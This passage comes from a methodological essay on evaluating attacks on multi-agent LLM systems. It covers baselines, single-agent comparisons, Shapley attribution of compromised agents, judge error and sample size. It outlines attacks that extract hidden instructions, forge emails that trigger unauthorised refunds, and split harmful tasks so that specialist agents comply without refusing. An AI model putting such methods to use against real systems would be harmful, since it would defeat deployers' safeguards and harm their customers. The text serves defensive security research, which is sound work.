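Only the 21% and the 81% are measurements. The 34% and the 51% come from the formula above, and the real values could be quite different. If AutoDAN-Turbo's prompts reached 65% inside the template, delivery would explain most of ReMAS's lead, but if they stayed near 34%, the rewritten prompts would explain most of it. The main comparison omits the prompts that Jia and colleagues started with, so the top row would show how much either method adds to them. A third column could use a single hand-written sentence that names the intended agent, to test whether the routing problem is easy enough to solve without reinforcement learning.

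To find out whether the method or the information matters more, the researcher would then retrain AutoDAN-Turbo with a score that includes the coordinator's choice and the forwarded text, and train a version of ReMAS on final answers alone. Jia and colleagues' ablations (tests with a component removed) cover only the rewriting stage. Success fell sharply without the pool of strategies that ReMAS collects from its earlier attempts. The pool is therefore useful to ReMAS, but AutoDAN-Turbo has a strategy library too, so the pool can't explain why one beats the other.

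Jia and colleagues also neither test nor cite MASLEAK, an earlier multi-agent attack. MASLEAK appeared in May 2025 and likewise extracts hidden instructions through a system's public interface, usually with fewer than ten queries. It would need some adaptation, because it was tested on systems where agents pass their work along a fixed route and no coordinator chooses between them. But unlike PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, it was designed to carry an attack from agent to agent, so outperforming it would be much better evidence of progress in attacking multi-agent systems.

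### When a poorly suited baseline is still useful

Jia and colleagues chose attacks designed for single models partly because nobody knew how well such attacks would work against several agents. That was worth finding out. A company that tested its customer-service agents with PAIR alone would see a success rate of about 6% and might conclude that the hidden instructions were safe, even though an attack that deals with the coordinator succeeds 81% of the time. Xu and colleagues' fixed baselines are useful in the same way, since a bank that ran only those on its Opus 4.7 system would have found almost nothing.

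Comparison with a poorly suited baseline can show that existing tools miss a weakness and that a new kind of attack is necessary, but not that the new attack is a particularly good one of its kind. Any attack that got past the coordinator, or made two agents agree, might have beaten the baseline by a similar margin. Jia and colleagues' results give good support to the claim that "attacks for single models miss this weakness", but hardly any to "reinforcement learning is the best way to exploit it".

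AI companies have released stronger models since MAStrike and ReMAS were tested, and ReMAS's main results come from Qwen3-8B, which was a small model even then. Both the new attacks and the baselines may have quite different success rates on current systems. A fair test of either attack on a newer model therefore requires rerunning the baselines on that model. Otherwise, a difference in success rates could come from the models as well as the attacks.

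## Separating the effect of having several agents

An attack on a multi-agent system can beat well-chosen baselines even if its success doesn't depend on the system having several agents. Suppose a forged email leads the refund system to pay out $5,000. A single agent that read the same email and held the payment tool might have paid too. If so, the weakness lies in how the model treats emails, and rearranging the agents won't fix it. To test whether having several agents matters, researchers have to run the same attack on a single-agent counterpart, which is one agent with the same task and tools.

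Methods A and B, with their success rates of 65% and 40%, might turn out like this:

| | Four agents | Single agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 65% | 63% | 2 points |
| Method B | 40% | 5% | 35 points |

Attack A succeeds more often than B on both targets, so the retailer should probably deal with it first. But A's 65% success rate is little evidence of a multi-agent weakness, because A succeeds nearly as often against a single agent. B succeeds less often, but most of its successes depend on the interaction between agents, so changing how the agents check each other might stop them.

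### Four roles that interaction can play

Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction can play in a security failure. They define each role by what happens when researchers remove a relation between agents. A relation is a link through which one agent affects another, such as a message, a shared file or a handover of authority.

An inherited failure stays largely the same without the relation between the agents. An interaction-amplified failure can also happen without it, but interaction changes the failure's likelihood, reach, duration or damage. A composition-induced failure appears only when agents or steps combine. A structurally multi-agent failure violates a property that exists only between agents, such as the independence of two votes.

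| Role of interaction | Example in the refund system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | A forged email deceives the records checker, and would deceive a single agent equally often | A single agent that reads the same email |
| Interaction-amplified | The policy checker believes the records checker's summary more readily than it would believe the email | A single agent, or the same system with the policy checker reading the email itself |
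| Composition-induced | An email and a note in the case file are harmless separately but together pass for an approval | The email alone, the note alone, and both together |
| Structurally multi-agent | Two compromised checkers secretly agree on how to vote | The same system and the same vote, with no private channel between the checkers |

A single agent can't collude with itself, so the last comparison must keep several agents and a vote and change only how the voters can influence each other. For composition-induced failures, Yang and colleagues point to a study of "conjunctive" prompt attacks, which split an attack into fragments. The study tested single fragments as well as the combination, so it could show that the harm came from combining them.

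The labels do not cover the case where interaction helps the defender. If a forged email succeeds 60% of the time against one agent and 30% against four, a second checker is probably catching some of the fraud. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that interaction can reduce risk as well as increase it. Researchers who expect only amplification may never report such a result, although a company that pays for a second checker would want to know about it.

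### Building the comparison

A single-agent counterpart should run on the same model and have all the original agents' tools. The attacker should also have the same opportunity to adapt the attack to the single agent. An email that tells the records checker to pass a message to the payment agent makes little sense to a single agent, which might ignore it for that reason alone. Without some adaptation, the single agent would look safer than it is and the effect of interaction would look too large.

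When the attacker controls a member agent, the single-agent counterpart is less obvious, because a single agent has no policy checker to take over. Researchers could replace the checker with a lookup tool that returns the same false report. If the system pays equally often either way, the fault is that it trusts any report it receives. If it pays more often when the report comes from another agent, the relation between the agents matters.

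Merging the four agents into one removes the messages between them, but it also gives one agent both the email and the payment tool. In the original system, the records checker can't pay, and the payment agent never sees the email. The difference between the two systems' attack success rates therefore combines the effects of messages, roles and authority.

To isolate one of these, researchers have to change a single link and leave the rest of the system as it is, for example by letting the policy checker read the original email instead of a summary. Deleting the summary would be a poor test because the system might then refuse every refund, including legitimate ones, which would show up as lower success on benign tasks.

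Few evaluations make either kind of comparison. Among the 44 evaluation works that Yang and colleagues audited, 21 studied inherited or interaction-amplified failures, for which a single-agent counterpart exists. Only six of the 21 ran one. The other 15 attacked a multi-agent system or compared several multi-agent designs, so they show that the attack works but not whether it would have worked as well on one agent. Another count covers the 36 works that studied failures with no meaningful single-agent counterpart. Twelve of these varied the relation in question, as a method called MESA does by removing or masking the links between agents. The remaining 24 used some other control or had no clear comparison of this kind. (The two groups overlap, since together they come to more than 44.)

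### Thirteen architectures, one set of requests

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, ICML 2026) runs the single-agent comparison on a large scale, adapting three benchmarks that other researchers built for single agents. The attacker is a user who asks for something harmful. The requests keep the same wording throughout and there is no separate attack method, so any change in the success rate comes from the target.

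| Benchmark | Harmful tasks | Legitimate tasks | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART | 100 web tasks, such as phishing and fraud | 42 | 6 |
| OS-Harm | 44 desktop tasks, such as harassment and forged identity documents | 50 | 3 |
| RedCode-Gen | 160 requests for malware | 50 | 2 |

Hagag and colleagues compared 13 configurations. One is a single agent with every tool. In six others, an orchestrator directs the work in a star. Three of these have one executor, which receives a rough plan, a detailed plan or one action at a time. The other three divide the work among two, three or four specialists that each have only some of the tools. Two more configurations arrange the four specialists in a chain or a mesh. The last four use the four-specialist star or mesh, but let the agents also read either their own earlier reasoning or the full history of every agent.

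Each run ends in one of four outcomes. The system may refuse while planning, refuse after an agent has delegated the work, take some harmful action without finishing the task, or complete the harmful task. These are the completion rates for GPT-4o, a model from 2024 and the main one in the study:

| Architecture | BrowserART | RedCode-Gen | OS-Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
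| Star with four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The star is the riskiest arrangement for web tasks and the chain for writing malware. On web tasks, the mesh did slightly better than a single agent. Comparing each of the 12 multi-agent configurations with the single agent on all three benchmarks gives 36 comparisons for GPT-4o. The multi-agent system completed more harmful tasks in 27 of them, fewer in seven and the same number in two. Some of the differences are tiny. On OS-Harm, for example, 4.5% is two tasks and 15.9% is seven.

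The number of agents doesn't predict the result either. On BrowserART, an orchestrator with one executor completed between 3% and 5% of the harmful tasks, fewer than the single agent did. The rate was 38% with two specialists and 27% with three. On RedCode-Gen, even one executor raised the rate, to between 14% and 25%. With specialists, the rate fell from 26% to 18% as their number grew from two to four.

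Differences in ability don't explain the differences in vulnerability. Hagag and colleagues emphasise that attack success rates varied by a factor of up to 3.8 between systems that did legitimate work about equally well. On RedCode-Gen, the chain and the single agent differed by an even larger factor, 4.5, though they completed 56% and 58% of legitimate tasks. Lower ability doesn't explain the mesh's apparent safety on BrowserART either. It completed 81% of legitimate tasks, compared with the single agent's 93%, but when its agents could read each other's full history, it completed 98% of legitimate tasks and still only 8% of harmful ones. On OS-Harm, GPT-4o completed almost no legitimate tasks under any architecture, so ability can't be ruled out as an explanation there.

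### Why the specialists complied

Hagag and colleagues' main explanation is that dividing a task hides its purpose. In one BrowserART task, the user asks for an email that impersonates a vendor to obtain confidential project details. GPT-4o refused when it worked alone, but as an orchestrator with four specialists, it had them fill in the address, subject and text and then click "send". No specialist refused, because each received only one instruction, such as to fill in a particular field. The software starts every specialist with an empty history, so a specialist receives the user's original request only if the orchestrator passes it on.

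The breakdown by outcome supports only part of this explanation. These are GPT-4o's results on BrowserART:

| Architecture | Refused while planning | Refused after delegation | Some harmful action | Harmful task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 1% | 14% | 10% |
| Star with one executor, rough plan | 94% | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| Star with four specialists | 45% | 2% | 22% | 31% |

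The orchestrator reads the whole request in both stars, but it refused 94% of the harmful tasks with one executor and only 45% with four specialists. Hidden information can explain why the specialists hardly ever refused, but not why the orchestrator refused so much less often. The results with shared history also suggest that hidden information isn't the whole explanation. When every agent in the star could read the others' actions and reasoning, the completion rate was 33%, compared with 31% without shared history.

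The orchestrator's behaviour more likely came from the job it was doing. With four specialists, its instructions tell it to look at the page, choose who acts next and give a specific order. This may draw the model's attention to the next click and away from the purpose of the task. If so, a single agent with similar instructions might behave the same way. Researchers could test this by giving one agent the orchestrator's instructions, with four ordinary tools in place of the four specialists. A completion rate near 31% would mean the increase came from the instructions and had little to do with the presence of other agents.

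The comparison of topologies also changes more than the topology. Hagag and colleagues turned a star into a chain by removing the orchestrator and putting the specialists in a fixed order, so the star has five agents and the chain four. The change also affects what each agent knows. They suggest that mesh agents refuse more web tasks because each can see the goal, and that the chain fails on RedCode-Gen because its order of design, coding, review and testing makes a request for malware look like an ordinary specification. Both explanations are plausible, but neither describes an effect of topology alone. Yang and colleagues warn that features such as topology, shared memory and authority often change together, and ask researchers to vary one at a time or else report everything that changed.

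### Newer models and the floor

The newer models rarely completed the harmful tasks on two of the three benchmarks, whatever the architecture. GPT-5.4 never exceeded 3% on BrowserART or 1.2% on RedCode-Gen. Claude Sonnet 4 reached at most 7% on BrowserART and GPT-5-mini at most 5%. The two open models completed them much more often. When Hagag and colleagues replaced a single agent with an orchestrator and two specialists, the completion rate rose from 9% to 40% for Qwen3-VL and from 27% to 42% for Llama 70B.

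OS-Harm is an exception. GPT-5.4 completed 11.4% of its harmful desktop tasks as a single agent and between 6.8% and 15.9% in the multi-agent systems. Completion rates were low on BrowserART, but in one configuration GPT-5.4 more often started harmful tasks without finishing them. When its orchestrator gave a detailed plan to one executor, the system completed only 3% of the harmful tasks but took some harmful action before stopping in another 25%, compared with 3% for the single agent. The architecture's effect on GPT-5.4 would therefore look negligible or substantial depending on whether these partial attempts counted as successes.

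If plain requests almost always fail against both the single agent and the multi-agent system, the difference in completion rates will be close to zero, even if their defences differ so much that a stronger attack would succeed against only one of them. GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models, and its successors may refuse plain requests even more reliably, so researchers who want to study architecture on current models will need attacks that succeed at least some of the time.

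### Why a ranking of attacks may not carry over

Hagag and colleagues' results suggest that a ranking of attacks could reverse between architectures, although they didn't compare attack methods. With GPT-4o on RedCode-Gen, the single agent refused 84% of the requests while planning and 3% later. The star architecture with two specialists refused 14% while planning and 36% after delegation.

An attack that only overcomes refusals at the planning stage could change the outcome of at most 84% of cases against the single agent and 14% against the star. For an attack that only overcomes later refusals, the limits are 3% against the single agent and 36% against the star. The planning attack would therefore almost certainly do far better than the other attack in a test on the single agent, but it might do worse in a test on the star.

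Most claims about new attacks are based on tests of a narrow range of architectures. Xu and colleagues, for example, tested MAStrike only on trees with a main orchestrator, group coordinators and specialists. Its lead over other attacks might be smaller in a mesh, where no coordinator evaluates the compromised agents' reports. Researchers who want to show that one attack is generally better than another should test both on several architectures and report each result separately. If attack A beats attack B by 30 points on a tree but loses by 20 on a chain, reporting only A's average lead of five points would hide its loss on the chain.

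### An early comparison with unequal limits

Early work on multi-agent LLM systems already suggested that more agents mean more danger. In *Evil Geniuses*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2023) attacked three multi-agent designs by rewriting the description of the system's role so that its agents would accept any request. They concluded that the attack success rate increases with the number of agents, and described a "domino effect" in which one agent's compliance leads others to comply.

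Their comparison gave single agents five conversational steps in which to produce a harmful response, and multi-agent conversations ten. The extra steps could matter a great deal. If another five steps are an equally good and independent chance, the formula for repeated attempts turns a single agent's success rate of *q* into 1 − (1 − *q*)². The last column shows what this would mean for the single agents:

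| System | Agents | Steps allowed | Fully harmful answers | Single agent with ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 1 | 5 | 15.3% | 28% |
| CAMEL with GPT-3.5 | 2 | 10 | 29.2% | |
| MetaGPT with GPT-3.5 | 5 | 10 | 31.9% | |
| ChatDev with GPT-3.5 | 7 | 10 | 40.3% | |
| GPT-4 alone | 1 | 5 | 20.8% | 37% |
| ChatDev with GPT-4 | 7 | 10 | 38.9% | |

With GPT-4, the additional steps could explain nearly all of the difference between one agent and seven. With GPT-3.5, they could explain CAMEL's result but not all of ChatDev's. The calculation favours the single agent, because a second set of steps helps less if some requests are much harder than others. Steps in one conversation also aren't independent attempts. The calculation can't replace a test in which both sides have ten steps, but it shows that the unequal step limits are a serious alternative explanation.

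The three designs also differ in much more than size. CAMEL has two agents in conversation, while the agents in MetaGPT and ChatDev have specialised company roles, and their output includes programs and documents. To isolate the effect of the number of agents, Tian and colleagues would have had to add or remove agents within one design. Not every measure rose steadily with the number of agents, either. On GPT-3.5, the share of responses that were at least partly harmful was 42% for the single agent and 35% for CAMEL.

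### Locating the weakness with Shapley values

Once researchers have found that interaction matters, they may want to know which agents are responsible. Xu and colleagues use Shapley values to work this out, a game-theory method for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among the members of a team. Here, the team is the set of agents that the attacker might control, and the proceeds are the attack success rate.

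Let *v*(*C*) be the success rate when the attacker controls the group of agents *C*. Imagine that the attacker takes over all *n* agents one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of agent *i* is the average increase in the success rate at the moment when agent *i* falls:

φᵢ = Σ [ |*C*|! (*n* − |*C*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*C* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*C*) ].

The sum runs over every group *C* that doesn't include agent *i*, and |*C*| is the number of agents in it. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the agents in *C* come before agent *i*. The second bracket is the increase from then adding agent *i*.

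Suppose the refund system has two checkers, one for records and one for policy. The attack never works if the attacker controls neither, works 10% of the time if the attacker controls only one, and works 70% of the time if the attacker controls both. Taking over the records checker first raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, and taking it over second raises the rate by 60. Its Shapley value is the average of the two increases, (10 + 60)/2 = 35 points. The policy checker's value is the same, so the two add up to the full 70 points.

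Neither value shows that the checkers are dangerous mainly in combination. For that, Xu and colleagues use an interaction index, which for two agents is

*I* = *v*(both) − *v*(first alone) − *v*(second alone) + *v*(neither) = 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.5.

The index is positive when two agents achieve more together than the sum of what they achieve separately. Three quite different systems can have the same Shapley values:

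| System | Either checker alone | Both | Shapley value of each | Interaction | Success if one checker is fully protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both approvals usually needed | 10% | 70% | 0.35 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Each adds equally | 35% | 70% | 0.35 | 0 | 35% |
| Either approval is enough | 70% | 70% | 0.35 | −0.7 | 70% |

A retailer that looked only at the Shapley values couldn't tell these systems apart, even though protecting one checker would solve most of the problem in the first system and none of it in the third.

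The values add up to *v*(all) − *v*(none), so they exclude any success the attacker could have had by making the same request when every agent was honest. This is useful when researchers want to measure only the damage that compromised agents add. But low values could mean either that the system is secure or that it already fails without any compromised agents.

### What MAStrike's values show

Xu and colleagues found that a few agents accounted for most of the attack's success and that the majority had values near zero. The important agents changed with the task. The agent that retrieves transactions was critical in payment workflows but mattered little elsewhere. Two agents with high values didn't necessarily work well together. When the goal was to leak personal data from the engineering system, the data engineer and the site reliability engineer both had high values, but the interaction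 between them was weak. A company that protected the same few agents for every task would therefore leave some tasks exposed.

The estimates are firmer in finance than in the other two domains because Xu and colleagues tested all 64 possible combinations of the six agents that the attacker can control there (2⁶ = 64). In engineering and customer relations, they tested only a sample of a much larger number of groups, with an emphasis on small ones. Twenty agents, for example, would form 190 pairs alone. Some agents may have values near zero partly because the sample missed the groups in which they matter.

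MAStrike scores each pair of agents by adding their two Shapley values and their interaction index, then chooses the pair with the highest score. In the three systems in the table above, the two checkers score 1.2, 0.7 and 0, although an attacker who controls both succeeds 70% of the time in each system. The score isn't a success rate, and it also depends on larger groups that an attacker with a budget of two can never form. In finance, Xu and colleagues had already measured the success rate of all 15 pairs on their sample tasks. A simpler rule would be to choose the pair with the highest measured rate on similar tasks. Comparing MAStrike with this rule would show whether the Shapley calculation improves the choice.

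The Shapley values also depend on how researchers simulate a compromised agent. Replacing the agents' outputs with coordinated false reports, as Xu and colleagues did, assumes that the attacker fully controls every agent in the group. A real attacker might find some agents much harder to take over than others. Suppose that in the example with two checkers, the attacker's planted instructions always work on the records checker but work on the policy checker only 20% of the time, and that the policy checker behaves honestly the rest of the time. The success rates become 10% for the records checker alone, 2% for the policy checker alone and 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 70% = 22% for both. The Shapley values are then 0.15 and 0.07. The records checker now looks about twice as important as the policy checker, although only the attacker has changed.

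A Shapley value depends on the agent, the task and the simulated attacker. It predicts how much harm would follow if the attacker gained the simulated degree of control, but not how likely that is. An agent with a high value may be almost impossible to compromise, while one with a modest value may be exposed to attack because it regularly reads emails from strangers. The values also don't replace a single-agent comparison, because they compare compromised agents with honest ones inside the same system. They don't show whether one agent with all the tools would have been easier or harder to deceive.

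## Judge error and small samples

Every success rate so far comes from a judge's verdicts on a limited number of tasks. Even with equal budgets, good baselines and the same definition of success, a comparison can rank two attacks in the wrong order because the judge counted refusals as payments or because the test had only 20 refunds. A larger test reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct the judge's mistakes.

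### How a judge changes the rate

A judge can miss a real success or count a failure as a success. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it counts as successes. If an attack really succeeds with probability α, the recognised successes make up TPR × α of all attempts. The other attempts, a share of 1 − α, are failures, and the judge adds FPR × (1 − α) of false successes. Together these give

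expected observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to compare two systems on which attacks really succeed half the time. The judge is right in 80% of cases on both, yet the expected rates are 60% and 46%. These error rates produce their numbers:

| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 90% | 30% | 80% | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% |
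| System Y | 76% | 16% | 80% | 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 16% = 46% |

The judge makes 20 mistakes in 100 attempts on each system. On X, 15 are false successes and 5 are missed successes, while on Y, 8 are false successes and 12 are missed successes. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake together, so it is 80% on both systems despite this difference.

If the judge has the same TPR and FPR for two attacks, and its TPR is higher than its FPR, its mistakes shrink the measured gap between the attacks but don't reverse their order. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, true success rates of 65% and 40% would be measured as 69% and 54%. The judge's mistakes can reverse the order only if its error rates differ between the attacks.

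### Correcting the rate

Solving the formula for α gives the correction:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It gives (60 − 30)/60 = 50% for system X and (46 − 16)/60 = 50% for Y, both of which are correct. A researcher who measured the judge's errors only on X and also used them for Y would get (46 − 30)/60 = 27% for Y, widening the false gap between the systems from 14 points to 23.

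The correction is unstable when the TPR and FPR are close together. If they are 55% and 45%, the denominator is 0.1, so a chance error of 2 points in the observed rate becomes 20 points in the corrected rate. If the observed rate is lower than the FPR, the corrected rate is negative. If the TPR and FPR are equal, the verdicts contain no information about success and the formula divides by zero.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example, using exam questions instead of attacks, in which correcting for judge error with shared error rates made a comparison worse. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a true positive rate that exceeded its false positive rate by only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both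 models with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points behind, which excluded the true difference. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval that included the true difference but ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was better. A different estimator, which relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

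Researchers have to estimate the TPR and FPR from a sample that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty of its own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)².

Here *p* is the observed rate over *n* judged attempts, and people have labelled *m*₀ failures and *m*₁ successes. Judging more attempts shrinks only the term with *n*. With a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 30% and an observed rate of 30%, Lee and colleagues need about 200 human labels for an interval narrower than 10 points. This case is easy because the corrected rate is zero, so the interval can extend only upward. At an observed rate of 60%, the same variance formula gives about 640 labels.

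### How large the errors are

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with the majority votes of three people on 596 responses, about 45% of which the people called harmful. Gao reports precision (the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right), recall (another name for the TPR) and accuracy, from which the other figures follow:

| Judge | TPR | FPR | Success rate it would report |
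|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, trained for this job | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% |

The same responses would give an attack a success rate anywhere from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. The three general models used as judges are small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so stronger judges may do much better.

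Gao recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is 0.835 for the HarmBench classifier. This works for attacks that succeed about as often as those in the labelled sample, but precision falls when real successes are rare. An attack that really succeeds 5% of the time would score about 20% with this classifier. Multiplying by 0.835 would give 17%, while the Rogan–Gladen formula would give 5%.

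High agreement with another judge isn't much reassurance either. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), eight models sorted the same 900 responses into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% with Llama 3.1 8B to 24.8% with gpt-oss-20b. On another 900 responses, the Llama judge found no compliance at all, yet it agreed with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78% of them. This was possible because Gemini found compliance in only 14%, and most of the rest were plain refusals. Three small models caused most of the disagreement, but even without them, the highest compliance rate was two to three times the lowest on both sets. Bin Safi suggests printing how often the judge used each label, which takes no extra effort. If a judge reports hundreds of evasions and no compliance, that is a reason to read some of the evasions.

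Researchers who test their judge can still misstate how its errors affect the measured success rate. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which presents a jailbreak method, compares its judge with human labels on 279 conversations. The judge had a false positive rate of about 12% and missed about 15% of real violations. The paper puts the resulting error in the success rate at about 2.5 points either way. But the expected error is 12 − 27α points, where α is the true success rate as a fraction, and it stays within 2.5 points only if the true rate is between about 35% and 54%. An attack with a true rate of 10% would appear to succeed 19% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% would appear to succeed 78% of the time.

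### Why the errors depend on the attack

An attack changes how the target writes, and some styles are harder to judge. Among Bin Safi's first 900 responses, the reference judge found 26 in which the target complied with a request framed as fiction. The Llama and Gemma judges recognised none of the 26, while gpt-oss-20b recognised all of them. The small judges seem to have taken the story as a sign of evasion. Another judge, Qwen3-8B, recognised 8 of 10 successes of an attack that supplies worked examples, but only 53 of 152 across all the attacks. With such a judge, an attack that uses fiction could look much weaker than an equally successful one that doesn't. (The reference labels come from a model, and people who labelled a sample of the same responses found more compliance than it did.)

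Other attacks score higher because of the judge's mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had marked as harmful. People labelled only 1,437 (22%) as harmful, although they were told to count an attempt to comply as harmful even if the content was wrong or useless. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which makes random changes to a request and tries again, had the highest raw success rate but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision.

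The paper's title refers to the accuracy of four other judges on a subset that was half harmful and half harmless. The HarmBench classifier, for example, correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. The first judge had already marked every response in the subset as a successful attack, which removed the easy refusals, so these results don't show that judges are no better than guessing in general. The labels also can't show how many successful attacks the first judge missed.

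False positives inflate best-of-N success rates because each attempt gives the judge another chance to make one. By the formula for repeated attempts, a judge with an FPR of 1% has a 39% chance of recording a success on an impossible goal after 50 independent attempts. The correction for single attempts doesn't apply to best-of-N rates. Researchers can instead have a person read the attempt that the judge marked as successful and let the attack continue if the judge was wrong.

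Judge error can be worse if the attack uses the judge's feedback, because the attack may learn to produce responses that the judge misclassifies. Using a different judge for the final score gives some protection, but Schwinn and colleagues found that judges tend to fail on the same responses. Testing a judge only on an old, weak attack is also not enough. *MetaBreak* (2025) found that the SORRY-Bench judge made no mistakes on the weakest kind of attack, where the few successes were obvious and the failures were flat refusals, but made some on stronger attacks.

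Xu and colleagues found similar evidence in multi-agent systems when they ran several of Salesforce's safety detectors on complete records of MAStrike's attacks. Some detectors were twice as accurate for one group of compromised agents as for another. If researchers used such a detector as the judge, compromising one group could look more effective than compromising another even if the real success rates were equal.

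### Long traces

A trace, the complete record of messages and tool calls in a multi-agent run, gives a judge more evidence than a final answer but also more chances to go wrong. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) notes that a helpful-looking answer can accompany an unsafe tool call, and that a trace full of adversarial text can contain a successful refusal. *BabelJudge* (2026) tests whether judges notice calls to tools that don't exist and calls with wrong argument values. In the refund system, a judge might have to look back forty messages to notice that the orchestrator cited an approval the policy checker never gave.

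A judge's error rate can also differ between the architectures being compared. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) studied whether memory makes agents less safe and had a person check the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 855 pairs of responses, each with one response produced with memory and one without. The judge wrongly labelled a safe response unsafe 35 times without memory and 112 times with it. It attributed unsafe behaviour to memory in 161 pairs, but the person agreed in only 81, so about half of the apparent effect of memory was judge error. The same problem could distort a comparison between a single agent and a team with a shared case file.

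*AgentLTL* (2026) compared a model's verdicts on 1,917 tool traces with those of a program that checked whether the agent's answer was grounded in what its tools had returned. The two agreed on 77.6% of traces, but the program passed only 20.9% of answers and the model 6.4%, so random verdicts in these proportions would agree about 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.09. The paper attributes the disagreement to the model treating the program's test as necessary but not sufficient. If so, the model would never pass an answer that the program failed, and the two would have agreed on 85.5% of traces. But the reported figures imply that more than half of the answers the model passed had failed the program's check.

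Judges can assess traces accurately when they are given specific criteria. *LPS-Bench* (2026) gives its judge a separate safety criterion for each case, and the judge matched the human consensus on 202 of 210 traces. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that its judge disagreed with human judges on at most two of 40 cases for each model tested. With only 40 cases per model, the true disagreement rate could still be about 15%.

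### Text, tool calls and changed state

A program can detect some attacks by searching the software's log for a forbidden tool call, or by comparing account balances and records before and after the run. These checks avoid many of the mistakes of a judge that reads text, but introduce others.

| Judge | Counts a failure as a success | Misses a success |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reads the messages | The orchestrator announces a refund that the payment agent never sent | The system apologises and refuses after the money has gone |
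| Check for the executed tool call | The payment agent calls the tool for a different, permitted refund | The money leaves through a tool that the check doesn't cover |
| Check of changed state | A legitimate payment changes the balance during the run | An agent reveals a customer's address, which changes no record |

For Xu and colleagues' attacks, the log can prove that the forbidden tool ran, but whether the call achieved the malicious goal depends on the recipient and the amount. A check for the tool's name alone would count a $5 refund as a successful theft of $5,000.

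Leaks need a judge that examines text, such as the GPT-4o judge in the ReMAS tests. Jia and colleagues could also report the word-by-word similarity score they already use in training, so that readers could see whether the verdicts depend on how close a match GPT-4o accepts. For actions, *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) combines the two approaches by showing its judge the database changes along with the criteria for completing the task. Because the program establishes what changed, the model only has to decide whether those changes should have been made.

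### Requests that are not harmful

A judge may recognise compliance perfectly and still produce a meaningless rate if complying does no harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities and found only one clear violation. OpenAI's policy at the time prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including "generating campaign materials personalized to or targeted at specific demographics". Many of the requests are questions about whether the model can do such things, and don't name a campaign, a candidate or a group of voters. When asked for help with a large number of campaign posts, Llama 3 asked for details, which breaks no rule. Llama 3 refused the one clear violation, a request for advice on targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages.

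A model that refused this request and answered the other nine would have a success rate of 90% with no clear violations. Even if all seven borderline requests counted as violations, its true rate would be 70%. The 2024 study that compiled the list reported a rate of over 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It presented this as evidence that attacks succeed despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition, but the data don't support that conclusion.

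Correcting for judge error won't help if the people who label the sample also check only whether the model complied, rather than applying the actual rule. For the refund system, a researcher could write down which company limit each refund would break, ask someone who knows the policy to confirm it, and report doubtful cases separately.

### What 20 tasks can rule out

Even with a perfect judge and a valid list of goals, a small test leaves a wide range of possible success rates. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of an observed rate *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so halving it takes four times as many tasks. With 13 successes in 20 tasks (65%), a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 43% to 82%. With 8 successes (40%), it runs from about 22% to 61%. With 1,000 tasks, the interval would extend only about 3 points either side of each rate.

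A result of zero can look more conclusive than it is. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, it fails on all 20 tasks with probability (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

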